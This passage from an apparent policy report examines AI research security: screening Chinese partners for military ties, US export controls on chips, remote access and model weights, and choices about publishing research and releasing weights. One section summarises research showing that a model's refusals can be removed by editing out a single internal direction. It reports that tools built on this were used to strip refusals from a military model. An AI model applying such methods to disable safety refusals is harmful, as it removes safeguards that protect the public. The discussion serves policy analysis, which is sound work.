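The same partner can be acceptable for one project and not for another. A screener should ask what the partner would receive that it could not get from the published paper. For AI, the main items are unpublished code, model weights, training data, computing time and visits to the laboratory. The screener should then ask how much work it would take to adapt the result for military use. A method for reading hospital scans would need substantial changes before it could help a targeting system, while a method for steering a group of drones without a radio link would need few changes for military use.

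Many PLA requests look like ordinary civilian work, so it helps to compare the proposal with recent military tenders rather than rely only on the partner's description. If a PLA unit has asked for almost the same thing and the partner has worked for the PLA before, the partner should be able to explain who else wants the result.

### Two universities

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, one of the Seven Sons, is an easy case. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in 2001, according to 凤凰网. It is also on the Section 1286 list, the Australian tracker rates it very high risk, and it won 33 contracts in the Georgetown data. If its researchers proposed a joint project on drone navigation, an American group couldn't use Pentagon money for it, and the NSF's planned rule would exclude NSF money too. A European group with no American funding may be free to go ahead under US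 grant rules, but it should decline because it would be helping a frequent PLA supplier with something the PLA often buys.

Shanghai Jiao Tong University is harder to screen because it is a civilian university with strong research in many fields. On 14 July 2026, 凤凰网 could not find the university as a whole on the relevant American lists. Later that month the Pentagon added it and Fudan University to the Section 1286 list, as The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears* reports.

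Public evidence of the university's military work was available long before it was listed. Its president had praised its contribution to military-civil fusion in a 2022 speech, and it had agreements with the state aircraft and shipbuilding groups. A notice for one of its 15 contracts appeared in November 2023, two years and eight months before the listing. Someone who checked only the official lists in early July 2026 would have cleared the university and missed the award notices, which gave reason to ask further questions.

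The listing rules out a partnership on Pentagon-funded fundamental research, on any topic, unless an official grants a waiver. With other funding, the decision should depend on the laboratory and the project. Fifteen contracts show that some groups at the university work for the PLA, but a large university has hundreds of groups. A project on hospital scans could reasonably go ahead, if the grant allows it, with a medical group that has no defence funding or military co-authors. But a group that has worked on automated combat should not be a partner in a project on coordinating unmanned vehicles.

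### How often a warning is wrong

A screening result is hard to interpret without knowing how common military work is among the organisations screened. The numbers in this table are invented. In both rows, the screen flags 80 per cent of the laboratories that do military AI work and 10 per cent of those that don't.

| Invented group of 1,000 laboratories | Do military AI work | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
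| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civilian universities | 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Defence universities | 600 | 480 | 40 | 92% |

Most of the laboratories flagged at the civilian universities do no military work, even though the screen is fairly accurate. Rejecting all of them would end 95 harmless collaborations to stop 40 risky ones. Reviewing each flagged project more closely would help. If that review were as accurate as the first screen and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 32 correct flags and about 10 wrong ones, but it would also clear eight laboratories that do military work.

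At the defence universities, by contrast, 120 of the 480 laboratories that pass screening do military work, so a pass offers little reassurance. This is a reason to refuse most sensitive projects with the Seven Sons without a long investigation, and to spend the time saved investigating universities like Shanghai Jiao Tong.

Screening researchers by ethnic origin does far worse. Very few of the many scientists of Chinese descent secretly pass work to a military, so nearly everyone such a screen flagged would be innocent.

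### What over-screening costs

The US Justice Department's China Initiative shows what can happen when suspicion spreads too widely. It was launched in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft, but prosecutors increasingly used it to charge academics with hiding from American agencies their Chinese positions or funding. In 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases under the initiative and found that nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. Many cases were still open and some defendants were abroad, out of reach of American courts, so the other three-quarters cannot all be counted as errors.

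The academic cases brought under the US Justice Department's China Initiative had a poor record. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. They did win a conviction against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, for lying about his part in a Chinese talent programme. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no sign of bias in the department's decisions but acknowledged a harmful perception that it treated people with ties to China differently.

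The effect reached well beyond the researchers who were charged. In *Caught in the crossfire*, Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent. Some 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to reply, but even if a much smaller share left, the American laboratories that depend on them would suffer a serious loss. Some of those who leave will take their skills to China, which screening is supposed to prevent.

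Joint US-Chinese papers also fell by 20 per cent between 2017 and 2024, while China's scientific standing kept rising, according to a Quincy Institute report cited by Hu. The pandemic must account for some of the fall. In Britain, academics have complained that the tighter rules discourage collaboration, according to Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration* (2026).

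The Pentagon is pressing American universities to cut more ties. In August 2026 it gave 30 of them two weeks to audit their links with Section 1286 institutions or risk losing funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026). *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports that the audits had produced more than 80 "termination-related actions" by October. Virginia Tech, for example, sped up the closure of a joint programme with Xidian University, according to The Star's *US colleges scale back cooperation with Chinese institutions after Pentagon’s push* (2026). The decision is easy to defend because Xidian researchers have worked with a paramilitary police laboratory on distilling an American model.

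But some of the other terminations were precautionary and involved organisations not on the list. The Pentagon called the audits a success but did not say how many of the ended ties concerned work of military value. A university that has two weeks to reply and could lose funding has a strong incentive to cut a harmless link rather than defend it.

Some critics of broad measures accept that there is a threat. At a House hearing in June 2026, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency described academic collaboration as one of China's means of acquiring technology. John Yang, who leads a civil rights group, agreed with other critics that Beijing's efforts needed checking but asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer", according to Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*. The Pentagon's grant guide makes one narrow distinction of this kind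 by leaving undergraduate and graduate students out of its definition of an affiliation, so having studied at Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons, does not count.

### Decide, attach conditions and record the reasons

The person who proposed the project should not make the final decision alone, because they have the most to gain from approval. If the law or the grant forbids the work, it should not go ahead. Otherwise the decision depends on what the partner would receive and how strong the evidence of military work is. If the warning sign is weak, such as one old paper with a co-author at a defence university, someone should ask the researcher about it before the project is cancelled.

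Enforceable conditions can make a borderline project acceptable. The laboratory can limit the work to material that both sides will publish, keep weights and unpublished code on its own computers, and name the people who have access. The agreement can also require the partner to disclose new military funding, and allow the laboratory to withdraw if the partner is added to a restricted-party list. A promise not to use the results for military purposes is less useful, because the laboratory cannot check whether the partner is keeping it once the partner has the code.

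The written record should include the Chinese names searched, the version and date of each list, the evidence found and the reason for the decision. It should also include a date for another check, since a partner's status can change in the middle of a grant, as Shanghai Jiao Tong's did. Universities should record refusals too, because otherwise they can't tell whether they are turning away military suppliers or simply Chinese researchers.

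## Working out whether export controls apply

After screening a partner, a laboratory also needs to know whether the law lets it share a particular chip, model or piece of code. In the United States this usually depends on the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The EAR cover dual-use and ordinary commercial goods, software and "technology", meaning the information someone needs to develop, make or use a product. The State Department has stricter rules for items designed for military use, and those would probably cover a guidance model built for a missile.

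An exporter first determines whether the item is subject to the EAR, then how it is classified, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. If the answers mean a licence is required, the exporter then has to find out whether BIS will grant one. For much university AI research, the analysis ends at the first question because the EAR do not apply to published work.

### Published work and fundamental research

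The EAR apply to items in the United States, American items anywhere, and some foreign items made with American technology. For example, Nvidia's H200 AI chips are subject to the EAR even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

The EAR no longer applies to unclassified software and technology once they are published, with a few exceptions such as some encryption software. The current rule, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, counts software or technology as published when it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) lists examples such as journals that anyone can subscribe to, public libraries and conferences open to the interested public.

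Research can also be exempt before publication, under the fundamental research exclusion. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions* describes fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to proprietary research and product development. The exclusion covers information but not goods, so a professor can email such results to a colleague abroad but needs to check the rules before mailing them a chip.

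A university can lose the exclusion by agreeing to certain contract terms. The Chattanooga guide warns against any clause that bars foreign researchers or gives the sponsor a right to approve publication. The University of California's *Identify and Safeguard Controlled Information* also rules out side agreements with such terms, even spoken ones, so a professor who privately promises a company to keep Chinese students off a project could cause the university to lose the exclusion.

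The regulations are less absolute than these guides. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), government-funded research under national security controls, such as a review before publication, can still qualify for exemption if the researchers have satisfied all the controls and are free to publish. A note from the Bureau of Industry and Security makes a similar allowance for researchers who volunteer for government review. The same result could therefore be subject to the EAR during review and exempt after reviewers clear it.

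Americans need a licence to support certain foreign military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction work, even if they supply nothing subject to the EAR.

### Classification, destination and deemed exports

If the item is subject to the EAR, the exporter looks for it on the Commerce Control List, which gives each entry a code. Advanced AI chips are in 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment. Computers containing such chips are in 4A090. Software entries use D instead of A, and technology entries use E. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is called EAR99, and exporters can send it to most places without a licence unless the recipient or the use is restricted. Ordinary code for training a neural network is usually EAR99.

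A chip's classification depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The exporter then checks the code against the destination. For AI chips, the most important group is Country Group D:5, which contains countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, and US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China. The chip rules treat Macau like the countries in this group.

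Revealing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States legally counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Showing the code on a screen or explaining it in a meeting can be enough, but letting someone run a compiled program without access to its source code is not. The person's country is that of their most recent citizenship or permanent residence, regardless of ethnic origin, so a researcher born in China who is now a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. US permanent residents and refugees are exempt.

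### The recipient and the affiliates rule

A licence requirement can also depend on who the recipient is. Each entry on the Entity List specifies which items exporters need a licence to send to that organisation. Many entries cover everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items that other organisations in the same country could receive without a licence. Exporters therefore have to read the entry as well as check for the name.

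A parent's listing does not automatically cover a subsidiary that is a separate legal entity. BIS tried to change this in September 2025 with the affiliates rule, which extended listings to companies at least 50 per cent owned by listed organisations. The rule adds holdings together, so it would cover a company in which one listed organisation held 30 per cent and another held 25 per cent.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, after it had been in force for about six weeks. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. As of December 2026, majority ownership by a listed organisation does not by itself create a licence requirement, but it is still a warning sign that the goods may end up with the parent. BIS has not withdrawn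 the rule, so anyone planning a delivery for later in January should look up the recipient's owners now.

### The use and the new rule on remote access

Some uses require a licence even if the item and the recipient do not. For China, the general rule on military end use covers a specified set of items, while a stricter rule on military intelligence covers everything subject to the EAR. Exporters are responsible for what they know, and BIS counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, so a supplier can't protect itself by avoiding obvious questions.

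Until November 2026, export controls mostly did not apply to renting out computing power. BIS advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that letting foreign users run software on American servers was not an export if they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent time on the same chip in another country.

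The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, are exempt. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", or "SI", after a recent executive order, so searching the text for "AI" will miss most of it.

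"Significant" means an aggregate TPP above 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also applies if a data centre bought its chips for another purpose and later starts serving Chinese companies. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

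The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

The rule targets data centres abroad. A chip that an American cloud company buys and installs in Virginia has not been exported, so a Chinese customer who rents time on it does not appear to trigger the new requirement. Two members of the House of Representatives proposed a bill in June to deal with part of this problem, but with a much weaker control than a licence. The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

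The rule also covers computing power, not queries to a model. No export rule in force appears to cover distillation as such. Putting a distiller on the Entity List would restrict what exporters could send it, but would not make its queries illegal if BIS still considers remote use of a model not to be an export. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) reports that two senators introduced four bills in August to tighten export controls, track China's AI capabilities and protect American technology from espionage, but such proposals do not change anyone's present duties. For now, developers have to rely mainly on their own terms of use, account checks and technical defences to stop distillation.

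### Whether BIS will grant a licence

BIS reviews applications under a policy that depends on the item, the destination and the user. A "presumption of denial" means it will normally refuse. "Case-by-case" review means approval is possible but not assured. The table gives the policies for advanced AI chips.

| Transaction | Policy |
| --- | --- |
| H200-class or weaker chips from the United States to users in China or Macau | Case by case, if the exporter meets the conditions |
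| More powerful chips to the same users | Presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company's own site in another country | Presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips to a foreign data centre that will rent significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies | Case by case |

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing license applications to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming denial. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits the change to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to American customers. An independent US laboratory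 must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

These conditions protect American supply more thoroughly than they prevent military use. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed and an accountant can check the half-share limit, but after delivery the rule relies mainly on the buyer's own security and customer checks. BIS would struggle to find out whether an approved internet company had trained a model that the PLA later downloaded.

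Washington approved H200 sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. Tencent is also on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list. Being listed doesn't create a licence requirement, but the Pentagon and the department that approved the sales clearly weighed Tencent's military ties differently.

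Case-by-case review also leaves room for political pressure. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. A fast approval isn't necessarily wrong, but the speed makes the number of approved licences poor evidence of how carefully officials examined the buyers.

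In December 2026 a licence for H200s is therefore legally possible, but Nvidia has stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the previous quarter and had no plans to send more. She did not explain why, but Beijing's import restrictions are a likely reason, since Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because 600,000 chips at tens of thousands of dollars each would be worth many times $2.4 billion.

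### The control on model weights that never took effect

The United States also briefly had an export control on the weights of advanced AI models. The Biden administration created it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, covering the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Performing that many operations would take 10,000 H200 chips about 290 days at 40 per cent of their top speed on 16-bit numbers.

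The entry left out open weights, because published software and technology are not subject to the EAR. It also left out closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a better one. The control would therefore have loosened automatically as open models improved.

Exporters were due to start complying with the Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. This ended the control in practice, but the entry stayed in the regulations until BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster says that in the meantime it was uncertain which parts of the rule were still valid.

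The control probably would not have stopped much of the military use traced in public records. PLA tenders name open-weight models, which the control did not cover, and distillation uses a model's answers instead of its weights. The control would mainly have affected developers that wanted to store their most advanced closed weights in foreign data centres or give a copy to a foreign customer.

Closed weights remain subject to the EAR after the entry's removal because they are unpublished. They are probably classified as EAR99 unless another entry covers them, but a developer may still need a licence to send a copy to an organisation on the Entity List.

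### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Advanced chips are easier to control than training methods because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Officials can count shipments, and laboratories can test samples. Chipmaking equipment is even easier to control. The machines are large and expensive, and they need spare parts and visits from the manufacturer's engineers, which a government can cut off even after a sale. A training method is easy to copy, and a researcher can remember it after changing jobs. Once someone has published it, the EAR no longer apply and nobody can take it back.

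In *The GPT Dilemma*, a paper from OpenAI, Hickey (2024) considers how easily one state can tell whether another is using the ingredients of AI for civilian or military purposes. This is hardest with algorithms. Hickey considers computing power the most promising place to start, but still difficult, because the chips that run a climate model can also run simulations for military planning.

Chip controls slow civilian and military AI together, which is their main drawback and the reason governments keep adjusting them to suit trade negotiations. They are more practical than controls on ideas, but smuggling and remote access reduce that advantage.

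### Five cases

An American professor who has written a paper on recognising vehicles from the air does not need a licence to send it to a journal in Shanghai for publication. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) covered almost exactly this case, placing submissions to foreign editors outside the Export Administration Regulations if the author intends the paper to be published. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) rewrote the underlying definitions, but the current rule still treats submission for publication the same way. The paper's military value makes no difference as long as the information is unclassified and no sponsor has restricted its publication. The professor would need to consider separately any code sent with the paper that is not meant for release.

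A company that posts a model's weights on a public website for anyone to download and share doesn't need an export licence either, because the weights are then published. The model's terms of use can probably still ban military use, since the test concerns restrictions on passing the weights on, not on using them. But Meta at first gave the weights of LLaMA, the model behind ChatBIT, only to researchers who applied for them, and that release would be hard to call unrestricted. A company that wants to give a Chinese partner a copy before the public release has to treat the copy as unpublished and work through the remaining steps.

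The third case is a doctoral student at an American university, a Chinese citizen on a student visa, who needs a research group's unpublished code. If the code comes from fundamental research that the group intends to publish, the student can use it without a licence. If a company supplied the code under a confidentiality agreement, the fundamental research exclusion does not cover it, and showing it to the student is a deemed export to China, so the university has to classify the code. Ordinary training code is probably EAR99, and the student's citizenship alone would not require a licence. Code for producing advanced chipmaking equipment could well require one, and the student should not see it until the university has determined whether it does. The university should also ask whether the student still works for a listed institution, which could then count as a recipient.

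Researchers at a university on the Entity List, such as Northwestern Polytechnical University, may want to use an American company's closed model. If they would only send questions to a model on a server in the United States, BIS's long-standing position suggests that there is no export and that no licence is needed. This is the least settled of the five conclusions. It depends on old advisory opinions about ordinary software, and Wiley notes that the new rule has already narrowed them. The conclusion also does not hold if the answers would contain controlled technology, or if an American company knew it was supporting military intelligence. Sending the university a copy of the weights would be an export, and the company would have to check whether the university's entry covers them. The company can refuse either request.

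The last case is a Chinese AI company that wants to rent 2,000 H200s from a Malaysian data centre to train a language model. The chips have a combined TPP of about 31.6 million, well above the threshold. If the data centre still has to buy them, the exporter needs a licence, both because the customer is Chinese and because Malaysia is one of the five new countries. If the data centre already has them, it needs its own licence before providing the service. The exemption for recommender systems doesn't cover language models. BIS would consider the application case by case, so the data centre should not promise the customer a start date. A student in Beijing who rents eight of the same chips for a weekend would be far below the threshold, but the provider would still have to check for listed recipients and military uses.

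### European and Chinese rules

The European Union has a common list of dual-use items under a 2021 regulation, but national governments issue the licences. Emailing controlled technology abroad counts as an export, as it does in the United States. The EU also exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research. Its definition of basic research excludes work aimed mainly at a practical goal, so an applied AI project with unpublished results could qualify for the American exclusion but not the European one. The EU has no general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule, so a university in Paris can usually share code with a Chinese doctoral student on campus. However, the EU does restrict technical assistance to foreign visitors for certain weapons and military uses.

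China has had a general export control law since 2020, which in some ways restricts software more than the American rules do. Its catalogue of restricted technologies includes algorithms for personalised recommendations, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. The law also covers Chinese citizens and organisations that provide controlled items to foreigners, wherever they do so.

Beijing also has its own list of foreign organisations. In April 2025 it banned exports of dual-use items to 16 American entities, and it later suspended the ban. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry extended the suspension for two months from 10 November, following trade talks with Washington. Exporters still have to apply for a licence. The American suspension of the affiliates rule ends at almost the same time, and BIS gave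 no reason for the date. The most likely explanation is that each government is keeping its measure in reserve while they negotiate, in which case both could return in January if the talks fail.

### Complying with the rules

A laboratory that regularly shares technology needs a named person who can stop a transfer, because researchers under deadline tend to assume their work is exempt. That person should see contracts before anyone signs them, because a publication restriction is easy to negotiate away then but may be impossible to remove once a foreign student has joined the project.

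For each transfer, the laboratory should record why the item is exempt or how it classified the item, who will receive it, and how the recipient said they would use it. If part of a project is controlled, laboratories usually adopt a technology control plan that specifies who may open the files and where the group may discuss them, so the rest of the project can stay open. Exporters must keep their records for five years. BIS estimates that completing a licence application takes about half an hour, but gathering the technical details and customer information takes far longer.

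Data centres now have to do much of the same work. They must find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers, add up the computing power those customers use across linked sites, and check again when a contract changes. A billing address isn't enough, because a company registered in Singapore may have a parent in Beijing.

When it is unclear whether controls apply, an exporter can ask BIS for a formal classification or an advisory opinion and wait for the reply. An exporter that discovers a mistake should stop further transfers and get legal advice about reporting it. BIS treats voluntary disclosure as a reason for leniency. Deliberate violations can lead to up to 20 years in prison.

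## Deciding what to publish and what weights to release

Export law mostly leaves published research alone, so researchers, their employers and their funders usually decide whether to publish. In the United States, they start from National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in September 1985. The directive, titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. The results should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", according to a White House (1985) statement from the same month. An agency that wants to control such research has to classify it, which means formally declaring it secret and limiting access to people with clearances. Officials can't restrict an unclassified paper unless a statute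 allows it.

### The reasoning behind the directive, and whether it still stands

*Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a physics editorial that welcomed the directive, traces the argument over scientific secrecy to a Pentagon advisory board's Bucy report of 1976. The case for openness comes largely from *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a National Academies report by a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel agreed that a lot of American technology was reaching the Soviet military, but found that open university research accounted for very little of it and that espionage and equipment sales mattered more. It also argued that the United States stayed ahead by making discoveries faster than its rivals, and that secrecy would slow discovery because scientists need to see and criticise each other's work.

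The Corson panel accepted limits on a small grey area of research that met all four of its conditions. The technology had to be developing quickly, with a short path from science to application. It had to have direct military uses, or be dual use and involve production techniques. It had to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit soon. The United States had to be its only source, apart from friendly countries that protected it equally well. AI easily meets the condition about speed, and some of it meets the two about military value. Most published AI research fails the last condition because Chinese laboratories publish similar methods and release strong open weights, so under the panel's test most AI research should stay open.

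University presidents had argued that the government should classify anything it really needed to protect, according to LSU Health Sciences Center's background to the directive. That gives researchers a clear rule. But the directive makes an exception for restrictions in "applicable U.S. statutes", which leaves room for export-control law. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a commentary on the directive, warned of a loophole in the text and in the accompanying memo to Cabinet officers.

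NSDD-189 is still in force. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called it "still-current" in March, and COGR, an association of research universities, says the Pentagon has reaffirmed its commitment to it. But Mayer Brown also sees signs that the government may narrow its protection for riskier projects and collaborators. Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) reports that an August 2026 strategy called for automated vetting of research proposals and continuous monitoring of funded projects "without inhibiting the productivity" of research. The strategy also increases restrictions on passing know-how to China in AI and other fields, according to AIP's *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026). The Pentagon's bans on funding work with listed institutions restrict who takes part in research, but the finished papers remain public.

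NSDD-189 doesn't cover research that a company pays for itself, and the government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. For the most capable models, the developer's publication policy therefore matters more than the directive.

### The options between full publication and secrecy

A laboratory can treat the parts of a project differently, for example by publishing the paper in full but keeping the weights on its own servers.

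| Option | What outsiders get | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full publication | Paper, code, data and weights | Nobody can take it back |
| Delay | The same things, some months later | Someone else may publish first |
| Omitting details | The finding without the code or a key step | Outsiders can't check it, and experts may fill the gap |
| Private disclosure | Full details, but only for people who can act on them | Everyone else has to trust them |
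| Hosted access | A model's answers, from the developer's servers | Users can distil the answers |
| Gated weights | A copy for approved users | One leak ends the control |
| Secrecy | Nothing | No outside scrutiny, and thieves may still get in |

In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to produce fake news and spam. It released a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had released their own version, which they built in August with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The episode suggests that a delay lasts about six months when the method is public and the computing is cheap.

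Gating lasted an even shorter time for LLaMA, the model behind ChatBIT. Meta began approving researchers for access in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. After that, Meta's vetting could not have kept the model from a Chinese military laboratory.

The best-known attempt to omit details comes from biology. After scientists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals, the papers faced publication restrictions. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) reports that these restrictions lasted only a few months and ended after a revision. A freeze on federal funding held up the experiments for longer, until 2017.

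AI companies have become more cautious about publishing since 2025, partly for commercial reasons. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and more internal review. The embargo protects a lead over OpenAI as well as over the PLA, so it isn't good evidence of how seriously the company takes military use.

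### What decides between the options

Whether to publish a result or release a model's weights depends on how much the work adds for a military, who else could produce it and how soon, whether defenders gain from it, and whether the laboratory could undo the release. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe give the most useful framework for the first three in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Publication helps both people who want to misuse a result and people who want to guard against misuse, so they compare how much each group gains. In their framework, the attackers' gain depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. The defenders' gain depends on whether publication would bring more people to work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it would be to spread.

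In computer security, publishing a flaw often helps defenders because the vendor can send every user a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers not to assume that the same is true in their field. For example, no software update can stop an aerial camera from recognising a lorry.

Military use complicates the framework because a large army has its own laboratories. It can apply almost any research it reads, but it could also have developed much of that research without help. A paper or a set of weights may therefore add more for a small army or an armed group than for the PLA. A release should be compared with what such a user can already download, since a detector slightly worse than three existing ones adds almost nothing.

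Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest borrowing a category from biology, "dual use research of concern". It covers work that could reasonably lead to knowledge or products that someone could "directly" divert to cause serious harm. The word "directly" helps separate an aerial targeting dataset from a general paper on training neural networks. But they then put all powerful generative AI research in the category, which makes it too broad to help a laboratory decide which papers to publish.

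A laboratory can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so a short delay before release is worthwhile if the laboratory uses it to learn something. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a capable attacker might get out of the weights. They concluded that this version added little to what other open models could already do. They didn't test military targeting or planning, and EdgeRunner AI later built its 20B military model on one of the gpt-oss models.

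### An interpretability paper

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues found that in each of 13 open-weight chat models, one pattern of internal activity largely controlled whether the model refused a request. Editing the weights to remove that pattern stopped most refusals and did little damage to the model's other abilities.

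Other developers turned this alignment research into free software. FitzGerald and colleagues used one such tool, Heretic, to reduce refusals in EdgeRunner's military model. An alignment paper therefore contributed to a military model within about two years, and the two groups didn't need to be in contact for this to happen.

A laboratory with a similar paper today should probably still publish it in full. The finding makes refusals easier to remove, but developers could already remove them by training an open-weight model a little further, and other interpretability groups would probably find the same thing within months. Defenders gain a lot from the paper, because it shows anyone releasing weights that refusals are not a reliable safeguard and helps researchers find out why models refuse harmless questions. Holding back the code would mostly inconvenience students, since a competent engineer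 could rewrite it from the paper in days.

The answer would change if the method also worked on closed models through their ordinary public interface. The developers could then fix the problem, so the laboratory should tell them privately. It should also agree on a publication date with them, because developers have little reason to hurry without one.

### A vision model for small devices

The second decision concerns a hypothetical university group that has trained a detector for mountain rescue teams. The detector finds people and vehicles from the air and is small enough to run on a drone's own processor. The Chinese military experiments closest to combat used compressed models of this kind.

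Withholding the compression method would achieve little, since Chinese military researchers already publish on the subject. Joseph Redmon, who created the widely used YOLO object detector, gave up computer-vision research in February 2020, partly because of its military uses. Other developers published YOLOv4 two months later.

Releasing the finished weights and the labelled aerial photographs, by contrast, would save a user months of collecting and labelling images. The PLA has plenty of images of its own, but an armed group with a few commercial drones may not. Defenders would gain almost nothing from the release, and it would be irreversible.

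The group should publish the paper, its accuracy figures and the training code, along with weights trained on ordinary street scenes so that others can check the method. It should share the aerial photographs and the weights trained on them only with rescue services that sign an agreement. It could also drop the vehicle labels, which matter less to a team looking for a lost climber, although a model that finds people is still useful to a military. The drawback of restricting access is that rescue teams the group has never heard of will have to apply or do without. The group should review the restriction after a year, because it will no longer serve a purpose if someone else has released an equally good aerial detector by then.

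### Conferences and sanctioned institutions

Conferences and journals also have to decide who can take part. In May 2019, after the US government put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, the engineering society IEEE told its editors that Huawei employees could no longer review or edit papers, though they could still submit their own. Chinese scientists protested, and Zhang Haixia of Peking University resigned from two IEEE editorial boards. IEEE lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified that export rules did not require it.

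The ban would have protected very little. Excluding Huawei's reviewers would only have stopped the company from seeing papers a few months before everyone else. Excluding its authors would have been worse, because outsiders would have known less about Huawei's research. Most of what Cheung and Reuters learned about distillation in Chinese military laboratories came from published papers. Organisers should check which sanctions list an institution is on, since some lists forbid Americans to provide services, but they shouldn't treat the Entity List as a ban on authors.

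### The cryptography findings of December 2026

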